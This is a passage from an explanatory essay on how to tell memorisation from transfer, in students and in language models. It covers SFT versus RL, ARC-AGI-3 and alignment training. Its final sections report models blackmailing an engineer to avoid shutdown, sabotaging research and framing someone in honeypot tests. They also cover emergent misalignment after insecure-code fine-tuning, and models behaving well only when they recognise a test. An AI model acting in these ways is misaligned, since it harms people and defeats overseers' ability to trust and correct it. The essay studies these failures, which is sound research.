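The MNLI test used new pairs from the same source as the training data, so these models were equal at near transfer but not necessarily at recall. Later work suggests that the runs had learned two distinct kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the models relying on word overlap and the models using grammar in separate basins of the loss landscape, so gradually changing the weights of one kind into those of the other produces intermediate models that do worse than either.

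If scores roughly follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 points, two random runs would differ by 13 or 14 points on average. That is as large as the gaps between the two training methods on D1 and D3, and *The Generalization Spectrum* reports its main results without margins for differences between training runs. Programming models in 2026 may vary less from run to run than BERT did. The lead on D1 also reappeared with 256 problems and in a second model, so luck is unlikely to explain it, but the lead on D3 and D4 is much less secure.

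### The training method or the training material?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) usually differ in what the model trains on as well as how it trains, which complicates some researchers' summary of results like these as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". In the programming experiment, 900 steps of SFT with batches of 64 examples meant going over the same 64 reference solutions about 900 times, whereas during RL the model kept producing new attempts.

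Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the training material by changing whose solutions the model copied. They also tried reinforcement learning in which each problem came with a hint naming the key idea. All of these models scored about 0.6 on D0.

| Training | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying reference solutions | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Copying another model's solutions (GPT-OSS-20B) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
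| Copying the model's own correct solutions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Most of the difference on D3 and D4 disappeared when the model copied its own correct solutions, so the source of the solutions seems to matter more there than the training method. With the hints, reinforcement learning reached the same D0 score in 60 steps instead of 170, but far transfer was weaker.

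Compile errors are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap on D1. Zhang and colleagues found that 17.6% of the C++ programs failed to compile after supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning, and suggest that imitating Python text had damaged the model's C++. When the model was fine-tuned on its own solutions instead, the failure rate was only 6.8%, but this didn't help on D1, where the score was still 0.40.

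The amount of training material also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 12 sets of other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem.

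Hou and colleagues then gave supervised fine-tuning about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, and it came close to reinforcement learning on the other tasks. With about 138,000 solutions, including wrong ones, it did about as well as reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that the larger datasets contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. Supervised fine-tuning at its best beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of the solutions it used came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so it still depended on that method.

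The wording of the instructions may also contribute. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on one fixed set of instructions kept following the original instructions when these were changed. When the training included varied instructions and worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks. The programming experiment also used a fixed template, and every training example asked for Python.

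Matching models at a single point in training can mislead, because their performance on other tasks may still be changing. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on about 20,000 long mathematics solutions and found that performance in other areas often fell before it recovered. Qwen3-14B followed 64.2% of instructions correctly before training, 59.8% after one pass through the data and 68.9% after eight passes. A researcher who stopped after one pass would have concluded that the training harmed instruction following.

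A temporary dip probably doesn't explain the poor far transfer in the programming experiment, though. After supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions, the model scored 0.19 on D3 at 100 steps and 0.18 at 1,900. But Ren and colleagues used over 300 times as many examples, and a model that sees only 64 solutions may have nothing further to learn from them.

### Biographies that a model could recite but not use

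Variety in the training material made an even larger difference in an earlier experiment on facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone, so the models could not have learned the facts from any other text.

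They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the same questions about the other half. The models had been trained on the biographies of those people but not on any questions about them. This test requires only near transfer, since the facts are the same and only the format is new.

| Biographies used in training | Questions answered correctly |
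|---|---|
| One per person, with sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, with sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with sentences in a random order | 96.6% |

The models had learned the biographies almost perfectly in every case. Just before a fact in a biography, a simple classifier could read the start of that fact from the model's internal state at least 98% of the time. Enlarging the model and training it on the single biographies 1,350 times did not solve the model's trouble with the questions.

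The same classifier helps explain why. When the model was trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer no better than chance from the name alone. It succeeded only once the text reached the words just before the employer. The model had learned to complete a sequence in which the employer followed a particular birth date, city, university and subject, and a question containing only the name doesn't supply that sequence. When the model was trained on five shuffled wordings of each biography, the classifier could identify nearly every fact from the name alone.

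Birth dates fit this explanation. They always came straight after the name in the fixed biographies, and the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about them, a much higher share than for most other facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li also improved transfer without varying the biographies. When they mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one fixed biography per person. Models that recalled the biographies equally well could therefore differ in how well they answered questions about them, depending on both how the biographies were worded and when the questions were introduced.

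### Rote facts that became useful later

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) obtained a more encouraging result in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They had models memorise invented facts as pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol. A model might learn that "Cody Ross" follows "Gene Finley" and the symbol, without any indication that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother.

After 20 passes through 100 facts of each kind, Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about them. The researchers then fine-tuned it once on 50 of the facts, using a single wording such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on questions with other wordings rose to 76%. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. All eight models tested improved substantially after this brief fine-tuning.

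This result seems to contradict the biographies experiment, but the models memorised different kinds of material. In the biographies, most facts came after several others, and the model could use all of them as cues. Here the only cues were the name and the symbol, so the fact was already tied to the name, which a question also supplies. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had already learned a lot of language, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch. So rote learning may do little harm if the learner can later find out what the memorised material means and the cues in a question match those in memory.

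The same experiment shows a weakness in matched recall. Wu and colleagues saved copies of a model after different numbers of passes through 100 facts about authors, then gave each copy the same short second round of training.

| Passes through the facts | Recall in the taught form | Probability of the right answer in the taught form | Accuracy on new wordings after the second lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
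| 3 | 48% | 0.12 | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 0.94 | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 1.00 | 98% |

The copies with 6 and 10 passes both recalled every fact, so a researcher who matched copies on accuracy would treat them as equal. But the copy with 6 passes gave the right answers lower probabilities, which shows that it had learned the facts less firmly, and it later did worse on new wordings. Probability also reaches a ceiling, since the copies with 10 and 20 passes both had a probability of 1.00 in the taught form. After the second lesson, their average probabilities for the right answers to new wordings still differed, at 0.62 and 0.69. Matching at 60% recall avoids this ceiling, provided that the score measures recall.

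### Changing recall directly

Instead of holding recall equal and looking for differences in transfer, a researcher can change recall and check whether transfer changes with it. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, do this by adjusting how training penalises errors. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Their method adds a second loss, which exaggerates the differences between scores before the conversion:

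total loss = (1 − α) × standard loss + α × sharpened loss

Training is normal at α = 0. Raising α pushes the model to become more certain of its training text, while everything else, including the data, stays the same.

Zhang and Emami used five multiple-choice benchmarks and six models with 82 million to 27 billion weights. They added 50 questions from each benchmark, with their answers, to the training data and kept 950 out. They trained each model three times at each of six values of α.

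Accuracy on the 50 familiar questions rose with α for every model and benchmark, while accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. For GPT-2 Small on OpenBookQA, accuracy on familiar questions trended upward by about 20 points between α = 0 and α = 1, while accuracy on unseen questions fell by 0.2 points. Some increases were very small, however. The smallest was 3.3 points, or fewer than two questions out of 50.

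The largest rise on the leaked questions was about 38 points, for a 13-billion-weight model on OpenBookQA. Those questions made up only 5% of the set, so the extra memorisation would raise the score on all 1,000 questions by about 0.05 × 38 = 1.9 points, which an evaluator who looked only at the overall score could easily miss. The 1.9 points don't include whatever the model had already gained from the leaked questions at α = 0, when it was also training on them repeatedly.

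One result doesn't fit the claim that α changes only memorisation. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability, so memorising the familiar items should lower their perplexity and widen the gap between them and unseen items. On another benchmark, SWAG, the gap shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as α increased. Zhang and Emami interpret the smaller gap as a sign of stronger memorisation, but it could mean that the sharpened loss also changed the model's probabilities on unseen text.

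The unseen questions came from the same benchmarks as the leaked ones, so the stable scores are evidence only about near transfer. Combining this method with tests like D2 and D3 would show whether extra memorisation also leaves more distant transfer unchanged.

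## Teaching the model during the test

An evaluator who cannot find out what a released model was taught can teach it something new and test it on that instead. The evaluator puts an invented lesson in the prompt, or lets the model discover it by trial and error, and then asks questions that depend on it. The evaluator knows exactly what the lesson contained, as Mayer did with the booklets.

Bransford and Schwartz suggested a similar change for tests of people. They call the usual transfer test sequestered problem solving, because it cuts people off from outside help, much as a court isolates a jury. Their alternative measures preparation for future learning, which is how well earlier learning helps someone learn something new when outside help is available. For example, an employer doesn't expect a new recruit to know the whole job already, but does expect the recruit to learn it.

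The two kinds of test can give different results. When researchers studied how experience with one text editor helps people learn another, they found much more transfer on the second day than on the first, so a single test on the first day would have missed most of it.

### Plans and questions about eagles

Kay Burgess and colleagues asked fifth-graders and college students to write a plan for saving the bald eagles in their state. Nobody in either group had studied the subject, and both groups' plans were far from workable. None of the college students mentioned, for example, that young eagles imprint on the humans who feed them. The college students had better spelling and grammar, but judged by the plans alone, their extra years of school had made little other difference.

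The researchers then asked the students what they would want to find out to write a better plan. The fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, what preys on their young, and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones. Bransford and Schwartz conclude that the college students' education had prepared them to learn about the problem, though not to solve it.

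However, the study ended before anyone had a chance to learn. In *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) acknowledge that better learning is only an inference from the better questions.

### A lecture that helped some students more than others

In *A Time for Telling*, Schwartz and Bransford (1998) did let students go on to learn. The students were studying how people remember events and texts. Some analysed simplified data from classic experiments, such as lists of what six people wrote when asked to describe a visit to the doctor, and graphed any patterns they found. They were given no explanation of the data. Psychologists call such materials contrasting cases, because the differences between them draw attention to features that a beginner would overlook.

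In the third experiment, 36 college students worked for 80 minutes in the first session and 30 minutes in the second. A week later, they read about an unfamiliar experiment and predicted its results. The researchers counted how many of the lesson's four main ideas each student used.

| First session | Second session | Share of possible predictions made |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed the data | Heard a lecture | 43.8% |
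| Analysed the data | Analysed the data again | 16.7% |
| Summarised a textbook chapter | Heard a lecture | 14.6% |

If the groups were equal in size, these figures correspond to 21, 8 and 7 predictions out of 48. The groups were small, but weaker students don't explain the result. All three groups had already learned a different set of ideas by analysing data and hearing a lecture, and the two lower-scoring groups used those ideas more often than the ideas in the table.

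Without the lecture, analysing the data would have looked like a waste of time. The students' written work would also have misled a teacher, because the summaries contained 66.7% of the main ideas, while the graphs of the most successful group contained only 52.1%.

The first experiment in the same paper included a retention test. Each of 21 students analysed one set of data, read about another, and heard a lecture on both. On average, they answered 93% of true-false questions correctly, and they did well on both topics. But their predictions, which tested transfer, drew mainly on the topic whose data they had analysed. The true-false questions were so easy that they could have hidden a small difference in recall, but the difference in transfer was large.

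The third experiment had no group that summarised the chapter and then skipped the lecture, so we can't tell how much the summarisers learned from the lecture.

### Giving half of each group something to learn from

Schwartz and colleagues describe a 2004 study of 15 ninth-grade classes in which Schwartz and Martin filled this gap. The students had to compare scores from different distributions, for example to decide whether a high-jump record was more impressive than a javelin record. One group tried to invent a method, but nobody found one that worked in general. The other group learned a graphical method from the teacher and practised it.

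Later, everyone took a test that ended with a harder problem of this kind. For half of each group, an earlier question in the test included a worked example showing how to calculate a standardised score, as the final problem required. Students who had tried to invent a method and then received the worked example solved the final problem about twice as often as students in each of the other three combinations. The worked example made no difference for students who had learned the teacher's method.

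The test papers without a worked example measured what each lesson had taught directly, and the results were about the same across lessons. The improvement from adding the example measured how well each lesson had prepared students to learn. Nearly everyone who received the example followed its steps correctly, so inattention doesn't explain why one group failed to benefit.

### The same design for a language model

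A released model's whole training replaces the first lesson, and invented material replaces the worked example. The evaluator doesn't need two groups of students, because the same model can answer each question with the lesson in one session and without it in another. A basic procedure has five steps.

1. Write a short lesson about something that does not exist, such as the rules of an invented game, with a few worked examples.
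2. Ask the test questions without the lesson. This serves as both pretest and control. A high score means that the model can guess the answers.
3. Put the lesson in the prompt and ask the model to state the rules and redo the examples. This is the retention check.
4. Start new sessions with the lesson in the prompt and ask transfer questions at increasing distances.
5. Repeat the procedure with other invented lessons.

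The retention check in step 3 is easier than a student's because the model can look back at the lesson. Like the comprehension check for unusual number bases, it rules out misreading as the reason for failure, but it doesn't test memory. To test memory, the evaluator can replace the lesson with the model's own notes on it.

The evaluator can also allow feedback. Bransford and Schwartz describe middle-school students who had to choose the right tool, such as a graph or table, for a type of problem. Fewer than 40% of their choices were correct at first, but over 80% were correct after the students had one chance to try the tools and revise. A model's second attempt should use new questions, since feedback on the old ones may give away the answers. Web access is riskier because the model may find a published answer key.

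### A worked example with an invented card game

Suppose a deck has one card for each number from 1 to 20. Two players each play a card, and the higher card wins unless the numbers differ by exactly one, in which case the lower card wins. For example, 12 beats 7, but 7 beats 8.

| Test | Question | Correct answer | Answer if the higher card always won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Which card wins if the numbers differ by one? | The lower | The higher |
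| Near transfer | Your opponent has played 6. Which of your cards, 2, 5 and 8, would win? | 5 and 8 | 8 |
| Far transfer | Your opponent holds 5 and 8. Which of your cards, 4, 7 and 9, beats both? | 7 | 9 |
| Farther transfer | Name three cards, none of which beats both of the others. | Any three consecutive numbers | There are none |

The last question requires the solver to notice something the lesson never mentions. For instance, 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1.

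The author chose questions where the habit from ordinary card games gives the wrong answer, so the control scores should be low. These results for two models, C and D, are invented, and they combine the two farther kinds of question.

| Test | C without lesson | C with lesson | D without lesson | D with lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (20 questions) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Near transfer (100 questions) | 12% | 95% | 14% | 93% |
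| Far transfer (100 questions) | 8% | 71% | 10% | 34% |

Both models understood the rule and could apply it directly. On far transfer, the lesson raised C's score by 63 points and D's by 24, so C gained

(71 − 8) − (34 − 10) = 39 points more

If we treat the four scores as independent, the 95% margin is about 15 points either way. C is clearly better at reasoning with this rule. But all 100 questions depend on the same rule, so the margin doesn't apply to other lessons. C may also have learned a similar rule thoroughly from a published game. With ten invented games, the evaluator could calculate the difference between C and D for each game and check whether it usually favours C.

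### ARC-AGI-3, a test without instructions

The best-known AI test of this kind has no written lesson. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a set of small video games that players must work out by playing. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

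Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Early levels therefore act as lessons and later levels as transfer items. But ARC-AGI-3 has no separate retention check, so a failure on a late level may mean either that the model never worked out a rule or that it could not combine the rule with others. The recordings can help distinguish these two explanations, because they show each action next to the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a review of 160 of them. Starting some sessions directly at a late level would add a control without the earlier lessons.

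The designers also check transfer distance between games, and regard two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers consider it only if at least two complete every level the first time they encounter it. Of the 135 games, 25 are public demonstrations and 110 are private. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

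The score for each completed level compares the model with a fairly efficient human:

level score = (human's actions / model's actions)²

A model that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1%. A cap limits the reward for beating the human. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes only one-fifteenth of the total. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, using four times as many actions as the human, would score

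1/15 × (1/4)² ≈ 0.4%

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could complete many first levels slowly and still score this low, but even random play sometimes completes those levels.

### One model, two scores

Scores rose very quickly during 2026.

| When | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Not given |
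| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes the 70.3% from ARC Prize.

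The two setups use different harnesses, the software that controls what information the model keeps from one turn of a game to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The adapted harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

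OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over the setups in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with settings that kept this reasoning, and argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair.

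Both positions are reasonable because the two scores serve different purposes. A developer choosing a model wants to know how well it learns with the memory its provider supplies, while a researcher comparing models wants to avoid rewarding one of them for better software. The 37-point gap for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the model had often figured out how a game worked but then lost part of that knowledge between turns. The adapted run used a lower reasoning-effort setting than the standard one, so extra effort is unlikely to explain its higher score.

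### Practising for a test of learning

New games don't prevent score inflation if a model has practised on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of coloured-grid puzzles like those in ConceptARC. A developer can have a model generate more puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. With millions of these puzzles in the training data, a new test puzzle will usually resemble one of them.

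In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called cells containing a 3 green and cells containing a 6 magenta. Those are the usual colours in the ARC benchmark, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not name the benchmark. The model's training data evidently included material from ARC, although this doesn't show how much its score benefited.

A harness can also give a model the benefit of practice through the advice built into it. Researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. The advice helped in some games but was useless in others. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

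Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more general strategy. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights. But the public games are easier, and anyone designing a harness can see them. Zeng and colleagues also replayed games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, whereas the human baseline comes from people's first attempts.

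The official leaderboard excludes the public games and is meant to discount special preparation. A separate competition allows systems built specifically for the test. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

By September, GPT-6 Astra with its adapter could learn these games about as efficiently as the human baseline. The scores alone don't show how much of the rise since March came from getting better at learning unfamiliar things and how much came from practice with games of this type. A second set of games that look different and use different controls would help separate the two, as the school district's old Test C helped separate mathematical ability from practice on Test B.

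### Lessons that a model writes for itself

Some AI systems store lessons from one task in a text memory and consult them in later tasks, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether such lessons help with other problems. A model worked through a series of tasks and updated its memory after each one, sometimes with feedback on whether it had been right. The researchers also tested it on problems from the same collection that it never used to update its memory.

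The table shows results for the small open model Qwen3-8B with ExpeL-MT, the memory method that raised its scores most during the series. Each figure is the change in percentage points compared with no memory.

| Problem set | During the series | On held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | +9.1 | 0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +11.6 | 0 |
| APIBench (choosing software tools) | +17.5 | +5.5 |
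| MMLU-Pro engineering | +16.9 | +4.2 |
| MMLU-Pro physics | +14.1 | +3.1 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | +26.4 | −12.5 |

The average gain was about 16 points during the series and almost nothing on the held-out problems. Much of the gain during the series probably comes from ExpeL-MT allowing several attempts at each task. In a version with one attempt, the average gain during the series was 4.6 points, and held-out scores fell by an average of 1.2 points. Some held-out sets were also small. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a set of 24 tasks, in which case the 12.5-point drop would be a difference of three tasks.

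Dong and colleagues also tested the memories on problems from other collections. The lessons transferred even less well there, and the model sometimes did worse than with no memory.

Another of their measurements works as a retention check. Immediately after the model had stored a lesson from a task, they gave it the same task again. Accuracy often rose by less than 5 points and sometimes fell, partly because the model had already solved many of the tasks and had little room to improve. But as with the LOGO studies, if a stored lesson doesn't help even with the task it came from, its failure to help with other problems is not good evidence about transfer.

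### Learning from a prompt and learning in training

In all these tests the model receives the lesson as text, and its weights don't change. How well a model learns this way may not predict how well it can use facts it picks up in training. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite invented biographies from their training data but not answer questions about them. A chatbot with one of those biographies in its prompt would only need to read off the birth city.

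A company that wants a model to use its technical manual could put the relevant pages in the prompt or fine-tune the model on the whole manual, but success with one method doesn't guarantee success with the other. An evaluator could compare the methods by teaching the same invented card game to one copy of a model through its prompt and to another through fine-tuning, then giving both copies the same far-transfer questions.

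## Testing whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Developers also use training to shape a model's conduct, such as whether it lies, helps with a crime or tries to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as intended and misaligned if it doesn't. No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so alignment training always relies on transfer. Good behaviour on the training cases shows only retention. New cases with the same structure test near transfer, and different kinds of situation test far transfer.

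### Training on cases like the test

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published tests that put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour away. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

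Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it gives the model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and averaged their misbehaviour over three honeypots, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic published the tests after Sonnet 4 had finished pretraining, so its pretraining data could not have included them.

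| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, which the assistant resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with ethical reasons for resisting | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewriting of the answers | Not given | 19% |

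Ten thousand examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations made surprisingly little difference. Examples that also gave the assistant's reasons worked much better.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. In one example, a security architect at a power company asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure and suggests what the company's own staff should weigh. The assistant faces no threat of shutdown and has no email account to misuse. Yet this data worked as well as the largest honeypot set, with about 1/28 as much text.

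Anthropic's automated audit covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. The two models therefore behaved differently on the audit, although both scored about 1% on the honeypots. The comparison resembles matched recall, except that only one of the models had trained on honeypots.

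This doesn't show that advice is better training material than honeypots, though. Claude had rewritten the advice answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that step the advice data was nearly useless, and Kutasov and colleagues describe the step only for the advice data. Rewriting the honeypot answers in the same way and repeating the audit would separate the effect of the kind of situation from the effect of the quality of the answers.

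Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful about transfer in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the advice experiment, which is evidence that good conduct can transfer, because Lindsey's statement is about how often developers achieve this in practice.

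### Teaching the reasons first

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written around blackmail.

The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. They found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and did better on the blackmail test. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have raised all three scores. The correlation therefore doesn't show that two models with equal recall would behave equally well. The models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, so even this small change in wording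 affected what carried over.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, ran an experiment similar to Mayer's with the two booklets. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were identical, so the difference must have come from the explanations.

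The same method worked on a blackmail-type test. Misbehaviour by Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 5% after the model read about the principles and then trained on ordinary conversations that followed them. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the prior reading, reduced it only to 48%. For Qwen3-32B, misbehaviour fell from 54% to 7% with the first method and to 14% with the second. With many more conversations, the second method caught up on Qwen3-32B, but both rates were then close to zero and the test was too easy to separate the methods.

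Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a rulebook. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, while adding explanations of the same length instead reduced it to 2%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a failure. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. A third copy got neither set. All three then got the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

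| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents | The copies ranked as expected, with the "good" documents first and the "bad" ones last |
| Conversations | The "good" and "bad" documents mostly led to similar scores, which were at least as high as with no documents |
| Tasks in which the model acts as an agent | No significant difference on average |

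A researcher who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the documents worked. OpenAI's experiment doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the two used different documents and different later training. Anthropic followed its documents with training that targeted harmful behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

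Harmful behaviour can also carry over to new situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant giving users insecure code without warning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's group had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The 6% rate on 48 questions fixed in advance better indicates how widespread the problem was.

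Betley's group also trained models on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that these models did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The first result suggests that the insecure code alone was not responsible for broad misalignment. The behaviour that carried over seems to have depended on whether supplying the code betrayed the user or honestly answered a request.

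The control now looks less convincing. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers after the teaching-purpose training when the test prompts contained cues from that training, such as a statement that the task was educational. The original questions had no such cues.

They found the same effect after mixing insecure code with harmless conversations. They asked the standard questions once normally and once with instructions to write the answer as Python text.

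| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned, ordinary format | Misaligned, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. An evaluator who tests only situations far from the training data can therefore miss misbehaviour in situations close to it.

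Training on insecure code does not have this effect on every model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only 2 of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested, which were also large or leading models.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested copies of the models saved during training. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill before any misalignment was detectable, so two copies with nearly the same skill could behave differently on other tasks. They recommend stopping training early, but they call a copy "safe" if it shows no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code. When they used prompts designed to provoke misbehaviour, the early-stopped copy of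 Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one.

Some of the misaligned answers may have little to do with harmful training data. The position paper *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on odd but harmless preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. A judge model classified 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used misaligned code. These figures come from different studies, and the judge may have mistaken strange answers for malicious ones. They are still a good reason to measure misalignment against a copy of the model that had the same amount of harmless training, as Schreiber and Goldstein did.

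### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test, much as a driver slows down for a speed camera. The comparison with students is less close. Students nearly always know when they are sitting an exam, but this doesn't enable them to solve problems beyond their ability, whereas a model can pass a test of conduct if it recognises the test and can tell what the examiner wants.

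Suppose a model recognises a share *q* of the test cases and always behaves well in those, and misbehaves at a rate *m* in the others. Then

observed misbehaviour = (1 − *q*) × *m*

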